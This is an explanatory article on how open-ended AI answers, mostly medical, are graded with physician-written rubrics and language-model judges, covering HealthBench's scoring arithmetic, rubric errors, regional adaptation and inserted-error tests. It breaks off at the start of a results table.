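# Grading open-ended AI answers with expert rubrics and language-model judges

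## Why language models are used to grade open-ended answers

Rubric-based grading tests AI systems that answer in free text. Experts in a field list what a good answer to a given question should contain and avoid. A large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) then checks an answer against each item on the list. Developers use the resulting grades to compare models and, more recently, to train them. Much of the work concerns medicine, where the stakes are clear. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that over 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions.

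### Answer keys, word overlap and the price of experts

Older tests of medical knowledge can be graded without a language model. A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) such as MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of doctors' exams, and a few lines of code can check the model's choices against the answer key. By 2025 models had little room left to improve on these tests. Ethan Goh, who directs an AI evaluation group at Stanford, wrote that year that models were scoring close to 100% on them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Multiple-choice tests also differ from patients' questions, which don't come with a list of possible answers.

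They write messages more like one sent to a website of the US National Institutes of Health and reprinted in *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025). The writer sometimes dripped peroxide into an ear, let it bubble for a couple of minutes and flushed it out with warm water. They wanted to know whether this was harmful. In a paragraph-long reply, an expert said that drops such as hydrogen peroxide may help to clear wax and that people commonly rinse their ears at home. The expert added that the water should be at body temperature to prevent dizziness, and that nothing should go into the ear canal.

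An open-ended answer has no multiple-choice letter to check. A tester could keep the expert's reply as a reference and count how many words a new answer shares with it, which is roughly what ROUGE and BLEU do, two measures that came from research on summaries and translation. But an answer that copied the reference almost word for word and recommended cold water would score near the top, while a much safer answer, such as "That's fine for most people, just don't let the rinse get chilly", would score near the bottom.

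Yim and colleagues checked how closely such measures follow medical experts' ratings. On the set that contains the ear-wax question, three versions of ROUGE had correlations with the experts' ratings of between 0.13 and 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models from 2024, reached 0.39 and 0.43 when asked to rate the answers directly. This was clearly better than counting words, but the models still followed the experts' ratings only loosely. BERTScore, an older measure that compares words by their meaning in context, did about as well on this set, at 0.41, but fell well behind the language models on English questions about wounds.

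Expert readers remain the standard for all of these substitutes, but they are slow and expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that an oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour and that some tasks take several hours. In law, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needed 242 hours from 51 practising lawyers, valued at about $48,500, to assess answers to 30 tasks. The lawyers took a median of 4.7 minutes to grade one answer against a list of criteria. At that pace, one expert would need nearly 400 hours to grade a test of 5,000 conversations, and the same again for the next model. By contrast, Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, put 129,770 grading requests to five commercial language models in just under 24 hours and paid $236.69.

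### The basic terms

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or a model uses to grade one answer. Each *criterion* is a statement that the answer either meets or does not meet. In an invented example for the ear-wax question, a physician might write "Advises water at body temperature", which adds five points if met, and "Recommends putting an object into the ear canal", which subtracts eight.

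The *judge*, which many papers call a grader, is the language model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion or, in some set-ups, how good the whole answer is. A *verdict* is a decision, met or not met, on one criterion for one answer. Experts also give verdicts, which researchers need in order to check how good the judge's are. When several experts have graded the same answer, the *expert consensus* is the verdict they reach as a panel, by majority vote or discussion.

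Experts still have to write the rubric, but they write it only once, and it can then be used to grade every model tested. The clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reported a median of 18 minutes per case, or about $29.50 per rubric.

### Three forms of judging

Researchers also use judges for tasks other than checking criteria. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used two of these in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and gives it a score, for instance out of ten.

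Pairwise comparisons, single scores and rubric criteria demand different things of the judge. In a comparison, the judge needs no fixed scale, but it has to weigh accuracy, clarity and completeness against each other using whatever priorities it learned in training. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 45 pairs for ten models to 780 for forty. Scoring each answer separately takes fewer judgments, but the judge has to hold the same standard from one answer to the next. Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores may miss small differences and may shift when the tester replaces the judge with another model. Criteria make the judge's job much narrower. For a question about ear wax, the physician who wrote the rubric has already done the harder work of deciding what matters, and the judge only has to decide whether the answer advises water at body temperature.

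There is some evidence that language models grade better when they check an answer against criteria than when they only give it an overall score. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark with machine-written rubrics, grading by criteria had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores. The correlation for a judge without a rubric was 0.26, which could be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". Lawyers recovered this order better by comparing documents in pairs than by scoring them with rubrics. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores, and the median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric. Eight language models tested as judges also did better with comparisons.

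The gap in rank correlation exaggerates the difference between comparing and scoring, because with only three levels to order, swapping two neighbours halves the correlation. In individual judgments, the lawyers favoured the better document 66.9% of the time when comparing and 54.2% when scoring. Length also explains part of the difference, since the better documents were mostly longer. The researchers regenerated the weaker documents to reverse which was longer, and estimated that about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. They could not tell whether the lawyers were biased towards longer documents or fairly recognising thorough legal work.

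A rubric produces a record of verdicts that a physician or a lawyer can inspect one at a time to see where an answer went wrong, which comparison does not show. Yang and colleagues still see a use for rubrics for this reason, despite their results.

### From MT-Bench to expert-written criteria

A 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues did much to establish the practice of using one language model to grade another. They had noticed that fixed-answer tests did not measure something users cared about. Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B with further training on chat conversations, scored 52.1 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, while LLaMA-13B scored 47.0. When GPT-4 graded the two models' open-ended answers out of ten, Vicuna-13B scored 6.39 and LLaMA-13B scored 2.61.

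To test GPT-4 as a judge, the researchers wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to mathematics. They collected answers from six models and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to choose the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with these people in 85% of cases, and the people agreed with one another in 81%. Later work repeats the paper's summary of over 80% agreement, "the same level of agreement between humans".

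The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people comes from the easier part of the data. It excludes ties, including cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. That leaves 859 of the 1,343 votes on the first part of the questions. When all the votes are counted, GPT-4 matched people 66% of the time and people matched one another 63% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Agreement also depended heavily on the gap between the two models being compared, rising from 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models of very different quality. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the pairs were far apart. A developer checking whether this month's model is better than last month's is comparing models of similar quality, where agreement was about 70%.

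The study also did not test expert knowledge. A graduate student can tell which travel post is livelier, but that has little bearing on whether a judge can spot a wrong drug dose. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on pairs of answers in which only one was objectively correct. A judge built on GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 56.57% of cases, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figure is out of date, but the result showed that a judge can agree with people's preferences and still often fail to recognise a correct answer.

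Zheng and colleagues had remarked that GPT-4 seemed to have a fairly stable "internal rubric". In specialist fields, researchers began to replace it with an external one. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, had legal experts write criteria for its BigLaw Bench in 2024. OpenAI did the same for medicine in May 2025, on a far larger scale.

OpenAI's benchmark, HealthBench, contains 5,000 conversations between a user and an assistant, each ending with a message that the model under test has to answer. Fierce Healthcare reported at its release that some conversations came from language models and some from people trying to trip a model up. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 for each, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is the only grader. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar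 and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one criterion for a message about a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop. It gives ten points to an answer that, in its first sentence or two, tells the user to call for help. In Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test, the judge receives the conversation and one criterion at a time, so grading a single answer can take 10 to 20 calls. A formula then turns the points into a score. Several teams have since built similar benchmarks, and *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations to Japanese medicine.

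Later research has also made the 2023 claim more conditional. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, concludes that judges can align strongly with experts, particularly when the task is well scoped and the rubric explicit. Even then, agreement varies by criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a study in which Williams and colleagues compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria, and the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them. Agreement among judges also doesn't ensure agreement with people. When Han and Kim rewrote the unclear parts of a rubric for news summaries, five judges agreed more with one another but no more with human experts. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) add that a rubric doesn't remove the judge's own failings and introduces new decisions, such as those about weights and wording, that people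 can get wrong.

### Three questions about a grade

Suppose a model's answer to the ear-wax question earns full marks. Whether that score means anything depends on three questions that are easy to confuse.

A language-model judge may not apply a criterion as experts would. For example, it might mark a criterion about body temperature as met when the answer only said "use warm water", where a physician could have been stricter. Researchers can check for this by collecting physicians' verdicts on the same answers and measuring their agreement with the judge.

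Experts do not always agree with one another. Two physicians could well disagree about whether an answer is "warm". When several physicians graded the same answer on the same criterion for HealthBench, they disagreed in 22.5% of cases, by Borgohain and Mariathas's count. In those cases there is no single expert grade for a judge to match, and a grade that agrees with one physician's contradicts another's.

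A rubric can miss part of what makes an answer good, even when graders agree on how to apply it. Suppose an answer recommends drying the ear canal with a cotton bud. If no physician wrote a criterion about that, the answer loses no points for it. The judge and every physician on the panel could agree on each verdict, and the answer would still get full marks despite telling someone to put an object in their ear. Comparing verdicts cannot expose this fault because all the graders use the same rubric. Detecting it requires a standard of quality from outside the rubric, and most expert fields have none readily available. Yang and colleagues had to create theirs by instructing a model to write some of its documents less well.

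## How physicians' criteria become a score

HealthBench turns a model's answers to 5,000 medical conversations into one number between 0 and 1. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, but it includes choices that affect what the number means, such as how much one dangerous sentence lowers the score and whether a very bad answer can cancel out a good one.

### From a conversation to a number

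The Inspect Evals documentation illustrates the steps with a message from a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar, and she asks what she should know. The model under test writes the reply. The rubric for this conversation has six criteria. Under three of them, the reply earns seven points for giving instructions on safety monitoring, earns six for addressing her fear of needles, and loses eight for making up clinical information.

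Points run from −10 to +10, as Ravichandran and colleagues explain. A negative criterion describes a fault, so an answer loses points for meeting it. Such criteria are common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's questions and rubrics to grade the AI-written overviews in Google's search results, and about 30% of its 41,180 criteria described content to avoid.

The judge checks each criterion in a separate request and gives a short explanation with its verdict. A program then adds up the points of the criteria that the answer met and divides by the total of the positive points:

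score = (points of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the rubric's positive points)

Suppose a physician has written four criteria (also invented) for the ear-wax question. A model's answer warns about damaged eardrums and explains what peroxide does, but then suggests drying the ear canal with a cotton bud, and the judge overlooks that suggestion.

| Criterion | Points | Physician's verdict | Judge's verdict |
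|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against the drops if the eardrum may have a hole | +10 | met | met |
| Lists symptoms that need a doctor | +6 | not met | not met |
| Explains that peroxide can loosen wax | +4 | met | met |
| Recommends putting an object into the ear canal | −8 | met | not met |
| **Score** | | 6/20 = 0.30 | 14/20 = 0.70 |

One wrong verdict out of four has more than doubled the score. An error moves the score by the criterion's points divided by the positive total, here 8/20, or 0.40. In a rubric with 80 positive points, the same error would move it by only 0.10. A physician who writes a long list of things to include therefore weakens each penalty, probably without meaning to.

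The last step is to average the scores from all the conversations. Each conversation counts equally, although the rubrics in *Does the Citation Matter?* ranged from 2 to 48 criteria. Over thousands of conversations, a judge's random errors partly cancel out. But if the judge regularly overlooks faults, the mean stays too high no matter how many conversations the test contains.

Inspect Evals estimates the standard error of the mean by bootstrapping. The program draws a new set of conversations at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the mean. It does this 1,000 times to see how much the mean varies. With 250 conversations, the standard error is about 0.02. This accounts for chance in which conversations are in the test, but not for the judge's mistakes, which can matter more.

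Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o-mini as its judge, which is cheaper than the GPT-4.1 that OpenAI used. On the full test, GPT-4o scored 0.32 with either judge, but the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22 instead of the published 0.16. On a sample of 250 conversations, the stronger o3 scored 0.505 instead of 0.60. The cheaper judge seems to narrow the gap between weak and strong models, so scores from different judges should not be ranked together.

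### Answers with a negative total

An answer that meets only the −8 criterion in the table scores −8/20, or −0.40. Published descriptions differ on how to handle negative scores. The pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues' paper raises every negative score to zero before averaging, a step known as clipping. Inspect Evals keeps negative scores for single answers and clips only the final mean.

Clipping the mean appears to be the correct procedure. The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026) ran a later version of the test, HealthBench Professional, using scoring rules it extracted unmodified from the original implementation. Those rules also clip only the final mean.

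Clipping each answer's score before averaging can reverse a ranking. For example, two models might each answer two conversations graded with the ear-wax rubric. Model A meets the +10 and +6 criteria in the first conversation, for 0.80, but only the −8 criterion, for dangerous advice, in the second, for −0.40. Model B meets the +10 criterion in the first, for 0.50, and no criteria in the second, for 0. Their means are 0.20 and 0.25, so model B, which gave no dangerous advice, ranks higher. If the program clipped each answer first, model A would win by 0.40 to 0.25, because the penalty for dangerous advice would not lower the score of an answer that had earned no points.

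Ravichandran and colleagues' haemophilia example has a negative total. Their company's assistant, DR. INFO, did not tell the user to call for help, so it missed a criterion worth +10 and met the criterion "Fails to direct the user to call emergency", worth −10. This one omission therefore lowered its score by 20 points. The assistant earned 7 points for mentioning fluids to support blood pressure, which left it with −3 out of 25, or −0.12. The pseudocode would change this to zero.

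Negative totals matter most on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a published score of 0.02. The company reports 0.68 for DR. INFO on this subset, against 0.46 for GPT-5. If the company clipped each answer's score, as its pseudocode implies, the comparison favors DR. INFO by an unknown amount.

### What the criteria are about

Every criterion belongs to one of five groups, which HealthBench calls axes. Inspect Evals gives their shares, and Ravichandran and colleagues describe what they cover:

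- Completeness (39% of criteria) concerns whether the answer leaves out important steps, risks or next actions.
- Accuracy (33%) concerns whether the facts are right and whether the answer admits uncertainty where the evidence is unclear.
- Context awareness (16%) concerns whether the answer suits the user's role and region, and whether it asks for missing details.
- Communication quality (8%) concerns clear structure and a suitable level of technical language.
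- Instruction following (4%) concerns whether the answer does what the user asked, for instance in the requested format, without compromising safety.

A tester can apply the scoring formula to one axis at a time to see where a model is weak. There is no axis for safety, though. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a criterion that requires an early and clear emergency referral counts towards completeness. Leaving out the advice to call an ambulance therefore lowers the same score as leaving out a minor side effect, though by a different amount.

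Most criteria apply to a single conversation, such as the one about the dose of clotting factor for the haemophilia patient. HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which are general statements about important behaviour that physicians strongly agreed on. At least one of these applies to 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, consensus criteria made up 6,152 of the 41,180 criteria, or about 15%.

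OpenAI's released file for checking judges contains 60,896 grades from physicians, all on the 34 consensus criteria. A judge that agrees with physicians on those criteria may not agree with them on the specific criteria, which supply most of the verdicts in a score.

### Why a criterion allows only yes or no

Many medical evaluations use a Likert scale, on which the rater picks a number, for example from 1 to 5. A language-model judge can also use one. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge to score, in whole numbers, how well an answer follows a rubric item. The trouble with such scales is that two raters with the same opinion of an answer can still choose different numbers, such as 3 and 4.

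*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) compares the two formats on questions about metabolic health, which includes diabetes, heart disease and obesity. The Google team broke broad Likert questions into a much larger set of yes-or-no questions. Answering them all took people too long, so the team had the language model Gemini remove the questions that weren't relevant to a given answer. Gemini's choices matched the majority vote of three medical experts 77% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.83 (a measure that falls when questions are wrongly kept or wrongly dropped).

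Raters agreed significantly more on the yes-or-no questions than on the Likert scales. The shortened list also took about half as long as the Likert questions, and the imperfect filter did not reduce agreement.

The team then tested whether scores in each format would drop for a worse answer. They took the health data of 141 people with metabolic conditions and had a model answer questions about each person twice. For the second answer, they removed key laboratory values and told the model not to use personal data. An automated judge graded both answers. The yes-or-no scores were consistently lower for the second answer, while the Likert scores changed less and did not reliably fall.

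Yes-or-no criteria did better in the comparison, but the yes-or-no rubric also had many more questions. An average of many small judgments is steadier than an average of a few large ones on any scale, so some of the gain may come from splitting the questions up.

All-or-nothing verdicts also discard information. One criterion in the haemophilia rubric gives eight points for recommending clotting-factor replacement with a specific dose. DR. INFO recommended the treatment and discussed dosing but gave no figure, so it got zero, the same as an answer that never mentioned the treatment. The physician could have avoided this by writing separate criteria for the treatment and the dose. To avoid a related problem, the prompt in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* does not require an answer to include every example that a criterion lists after "such as".

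### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which Soskin Hicks, Trofimov, Singhal and colleagues describe in an accompanying paper. It tests how well AI helps clinicians, using conversations written by physicians. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the paper, 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed, and OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. Nearly half the tasks are consultations about a patient's care, 27% are writing and documentation, and 15% are medical research.

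Some of the conversations come from physicians' routine work with ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's version for medical staff. In about a third of the tasks, physicians were trying to make the model fail. OpenAI also included difficult cases at about 3.5 times their natural rate, so a score of 50 doesn't mean a model fails half the time in ordinary use.

One physician writes the conversation and rubric for each task, another checks the task's realism, difficulty and rubric quality, and a final review settles any remaining ambiguity. At least three physicians examine every task. Even so, *Position* (2026) found 28 criteria that contradict clinical guidelines.

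*Position* counts 1,135 criteria, about two per task, compared with a median of 11 in the original HealthBench. The verdict on a single criterion can therefore determine most of a task's score. The judge is a newer model, GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting. The standard procedure averages the scores of eight answers to each task to reduce random variation.

OpenAI also added a penalty for length, because a longer answer has more chances to earn points under an additive formula, whether or not judges prefer long answers. OpenMFM gives the penalty as 1.47 points, on a 100-point scale, for every 500 characters above 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer would lose 5.9 points.

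Another figure in the review suggests how OpenAI may have chosen the size of the penalty. Raising a model's verbosity setting from low to medium lengthened its answers by about 1,300 characters and raised its unadjusted score by 3.9 points. At 1.47 points per 500 characters, the penalty subtracts 3.8 points for the added length, which removes nearly all of the gain. *InclusionMed* applies the adjustment to every answer before averaging.

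OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers themselves. It matched them to the tasks by specialty and gave them internet access and unlimited time, but no AI. Their answers scored 43.7, while those from GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Without the clinical product, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8.

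In OpenMFM's breakdown, the system's lead over physicians was largest in writing and documentation (64.1 to 32.1) and much smaller in consultations (51.0 to 42.7). The system and the physicians were statistically tied on the difficult cases from routine use.

The Decoder points out that OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own models. The judge is also an OpenAI model, the same one that powers the winning system. But the task selection may have worked against OpenAI. Physicians rated difficulty by how OpenAI's models performed, so the extra difficult cases may be ones that those models in particular handle poorly.

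The physicians' score of 43.7 does not mean that they were wrong more than half the time. On the original HealthBench, physicians working without AI scored only 0.13, according to Inspect Evals. That score probably reflects short answers more than a lack of knowledge, since a brief, correct reply leaves out much of what another doctor put in the rubric. Physicians who worked with OpenAI's models of April 2025 scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone.

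Published scores on HealthBench Professional have risen since its release. In July 2026, the benchmark-tracking site LLM Reference listed GPT-5.6 Sol first at 60.5. On October 21, AnotherWrapper, another tracking site, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 69.2, followed by other Claude models, including Opus 5.5 at 65.6. It listed OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 64.2.

That order did not hold in *InclusionMed*, where one team tested the models under the same conditions. With GPT-5.4 as the judge throughout, GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 in every clinical specialty. When two models' scores come from different sources, a lead of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

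InclusionMed left the original HealthBench out of its index because the benchmark no longer separated models well. The standard deviation of scores across eight models, from small ones to the flagships of late 2026, was at most four points out of 100.

### Requiring a minimum number of criteria

Because HealthBench's formula is a sum, lesser points can make up for a serious omission. An answer to the ear-wax question could leave out the warning about damaged eardrums and still score 0.50 from the other two positive criteria. *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese benchmark from Alibaba, has a scoring rule meant to limit this. Each of its 2,500 cases has exactly 30 criteria, all with the same weight and none with a penalty. An answer earns nothing until it meets ten of them:

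credit = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, or zero if the answer meets fewer than ten

| Criteria met | Share of the 30 | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | 33% | 5% |
| 15 | 50% | 29% |
| 20 | 67% | 52% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

The team took the threshold from physicians' answers. Physicians from leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group graded their answers. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, which the team rounded to ten. But the median was nine, so at least half of the answers would have received no credit under this threshold. *ClinConsensus* therefore calls ten a reference point for coverage, not a standard of clinical safety.

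Under this rule, all 11 models lost between 19 and 22 points. GPT-5.2, for example, met 52.1% of the criteria but received 32.9% credit. Most of the drop is arithmetic, because the formula subtracts nine criteria from every answer, although *ClinConsensus* attributes it to answers that meet isolated criteria without reaching the threshold. A model that met 52.1% of the criteria in every case, well above the threshold, would get 31.6% credit, slightly less than GPT-5.2 received.

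The verdicts on individual criteria are more informative than the drop in scores. Models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of a case. In 160 cases, no model reached a score of ten. In one of these, about a cancer patient with suspected lung inflammation from immunotherapy, every model left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps, which would have appeared in an average score as partial success.

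The threshold still doesn't make any particular criterion required. An answer can meet 25 of the 30, miss the one about an emergency and receive 76% credit. *ClinConsensus* leaves weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed*, is stricter. It gives AI agents cases to work through in a simulated electronic health record, and an agent passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. Claude Fable 5.1 passed about 91% of the checkpoints but only 62 of the 100 cases.

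## What a rubric gets wrong or leaves out

Every scoring rule described so far assumes that the rubric is correct. If a criterion is wrong, the grade will reflect that mistake even when the judge applies the criterion correctly.

### Criteria that are wrong or contradict each other

One HealthBench conversation concerns a breastfeeding mother with postpartum depression. She takes sertraline, an antidepressant, feels groggy, and asks whether there is a good time to take her dose. Hisada and colleagues, who adapted part of the benchmark to Japan, found contradictions among the 21 criteria in her rubric. Three of them concern changes to the dose:

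- −10 for recommending a change, such as skipping a dose, without advising her to consult her psychiatrist first
- −8 for suggesting that such changes always require seeing a healthcare provider first
- +7 for suggesting that she split or skip a dose if fatigue builds up

A judge that applies all three criteria correctly would give −3 to an answer that tells her to skip a dose when she is tired and never mentions her psychiatrist. It would give −8 to an answer that tells her to always see her doctor before changing anything, so the reckless answer would score five points higher.

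One HealthBench rubric gives five points for suggesting caffeine against drowsiness and takes away nine for recommending more caffeine during breastfeeding. Hisada and colleagues attribute such conflicts to HealthBench combining criteria from several physicians without reconciling them. Their own physicians changed one criterion's score from +7 to −10 and specified a safe daily amount of caffeine.

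Some defects are simpler. In a conversation about a patient with severe chest pain, an answer loses eight points for explaining what to do while emergency services are on their way, although this is good advice and should earn points. Another criterion gives ten points for "incorrectly" stating that an unknown herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines, although the statement is correct. A third is unfinished and reads only "Uses heavily technical terms like." Eight of the 79 rubrics that the team adapted include the criterion "The response has no factually incorrect information", which gives the judge no facts to check against.

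Duplicate criteria can distort a rubric's weights. A rubric about leg cramps gives ten points for advising urgent care if there are signs of a blood clot, and takes away ten for failing to advise it. An answer without this advice therefore scores 20 points lower than the same answer with it, as happened with emergency advice in the haemophilia example. The Japanese physicians deleted the negative criterion.

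Such defects seem to affect a small share of criteria. Reviewers flagged 67 of roughly a thousand items, and about a third of the problems, equal to about 2% of the items, came from the original benchmark. Other physicians had already corrected some criteria before this review, however. In HealthBench Professional, the 28 criteria that *Position* found to contradict clinical guidelines are also about 2% of the total.

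### Criteria that bundle several demands

A criterion can be medically sound and still measure badly. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, looked for this in three medical benchmarks using RIFT, another team's list of eight ways in which rubrics fail. Four of them concern single criteria:

- A subjective criterion uses a word such as "clear" without explaining what would count.
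- A non-atomic criterion bundles demands that a judge could score separately.
- An ungrounded criterion asks the judge to check a fact without supplying the fact or a source.
- A misaligned or rigid criterion grades the wrong thing, relies on a false assumption, or is stricter than the user's question calls for.

The other four concern the rubric as a whole. It may lack a criterion that the question implies, count the same thing twice, be easy to game, or give similar scores to good and bad answers.

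Dixit and Hosseini had GPT-5.4 look for these faults in HealthBench Professional. It flagged 65.4% of the 1,135 criteria as misaligned or rigid and 29.6% as non-atomic. It also flagged 97.7% of the rubrics as missing a criterion.

These figures depend heavily on which model flags the faults. When the researchers used five models and counted only the faults that most of them flagged, the shares fell to 55.9% for misaligned or rigid criteria and 11.3% for non-atomic ones. They measured agreement between models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The models agreed little about which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the fault. They agreed much more when grading whether answers met the criteria, where the average kappa was between 0.74 and 0.88.

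The definition of a rigid criterion also fits some good criteria. The person who wrote about ear wax didn't ask about eardrums, so a model could flag a criterion requiring a warning about them. But physicians are useful as rubric writers partly because they know what patients should have asked. No clinicians checked the flags, and the 65.4% probably includes many criteria that a clinician would keep.

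The evidence on bundling is stronger because Dixit and Hosseini tested how it affects scores. Suppose a criterion for the ear-wax question gives six points for naming at least one of three warning signs: pain, discharge or hearing loss. An answer that names only pain gets all six, but it would get two if the criterion were split into three worth two points each. If the original criterion required all three signs, an answer that named two would get nothing before the split and four points after it.

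Splitting should therefore lower scores for "at least one of" criteria and raise them for "all of" criteria. (For penalties, the directions reverse.) A judge that had merely become stricter would lower scores for both, so this pattern can rule out that explanation.

The researchers split the bundled criteria in HealthBench Professional and had the same judge grade the same answers again. As predicted, scores fell in conversations with an "at least one of" criterion and rose in those with an "all of" criterion. The drop was 8.4 points out of 100 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge and 15.9 points with GPT-5.4. The rise was 18.9 points.

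Across the whole benchmark, the effects were much smaller. When Dixit and Hosseini split every bundle and compared six models, scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points and the ranking did not change. On LiveMedBench, the effects were under one point. On MentalHealthBench, where over half of the "at least one of" criteria are penalties, most scores rose slightly.

Dixit and Hosseini recommend that benchmark authors split bundled demands into separate criteria. That makes sense for warning signs, since each extra sign helps the patient, but less sense for alternatives. A physician who would accept either paracetamol or ibuprofen does not want an answer to lose half the points for naming only one. Requiring every item for credit can also be right, for instance when a dose is useless without the interval between doses. The experiment shows that bundling changes scores, but, as the researchers acknowledge,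 only the physician who wrote the criterion can say which score was intended.

### Criteria that hold only in some places

HealthBench's physicians wrote criteria for the countries where its conversations take place. One conversation, in Brazilian Portuguese, is about acute chest pain, and its rubric correctly requires the answer to give a Brazilian emergency number. Hisada and colleagues tested a translation of the benchmark for use in Japan.

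When asked about the chest pain in Japanese, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119 for an ambulance and not to drive. It also mentioned #7119, a Japanese advice line. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated rubric, losing points for not giving a Brazilian number and not suggesting aspirin. It scored 0.84 under a rubric that physicians had adapted to Japan, although only four of the 25 verdicts had changed. Of 54 answers to this question from 18 models, none earned the nine points for the emergency call under the translated rubric, while 48 did under the adapted one.

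The team made both versions for 79 conversations with patients or other lay users. GPT-5.5 translated each case, searched for Japanese sources, and proposed changes. For every criterion, a specialist physician chose the translation or the proposed change, rewrote the criterion, or deleted it. Two other physicians then reviewed the case, and a final review settled disagreements. The specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch.

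GPT-5.5 was good at replacing the names of institutions, drugs and guidelines. It tended to make criteria longer, while the physicians removed duplicates, split criteria and changed weights. The model had instructions not to delete or split criteria or change their weights, so these results don't show whether it could have done that work too.

Replacing names is not always enough. In a case about cough syrup, the Japanese product had different ingredients from the original. If the physicians had changed only the name, the criterion would have penalised an accurate statement about the Japanese product. Criteria can also go out of date, and the team had to account for new Japanese guidelines on high blood pressure from 2025.

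To measure the effect on verdicts, the researchers took the 44 cases in which the conversation was the same in both versions and graded the same answers with both rubrics, using a judge they had checked against physicians. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria. Some of this was noise, since 7.3% of verdicts changed when the judge graded unmodified criteria a second time. The verdict changed on 10.7% of the criteria that GPT-5.5 had only translated differently and on 25.5% of those it had adapted to Japanese practice.

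The models' ranking changed much less. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings, was 0.817, meaning that about 91% of the pairs were in the same order. The mean score rose by only 0.027 with the adapted benchmark, partly because losses on some criteria offset gains on others.

The strongest models gained more than the average. Claude Opus 5.5 rose by 0.078, while the small Qwen3-8B fell by 0.021, a drop that may be due to chance. The stronger models probably gained more because they knew more about Japanese healthcare, and the translated rubrics had given them no credit for it. On the criteria specific to Japan, Opus 5.5 scored 0.67 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.21.

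A hospital in Japan could therefore use the translated benchmark to make a rough shortlist of models, but not to check whether a model gives patients the right emergency number. The 79 cases also don't show how often HealthBench's criteria depend on the country, because the team deliberately included many cases that seemed to need changes.

### Errors that no criterion mentions

An answer about a child's ear infection recommends pain medicine "like acetaminophen or ibuprofen". If someone changes this to "like aspirin", the advice becomes dangerous, because aspirin can give children Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness. The rest of the answer is unchanged, so its score falls only if the rubric has a criterion that the change affects.

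Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, made thousands of such changes. OpenAI's o3 first answered questions from three medical benchmarks. Two models selected which of 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, could fit each answer, and a third inserted one error and left the rest unchanged. A program checked the size of the edit, and another model checked that the error was present and could affect the patient's care. The benchmark's usual judge then graded the original and altered answers separately.

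| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
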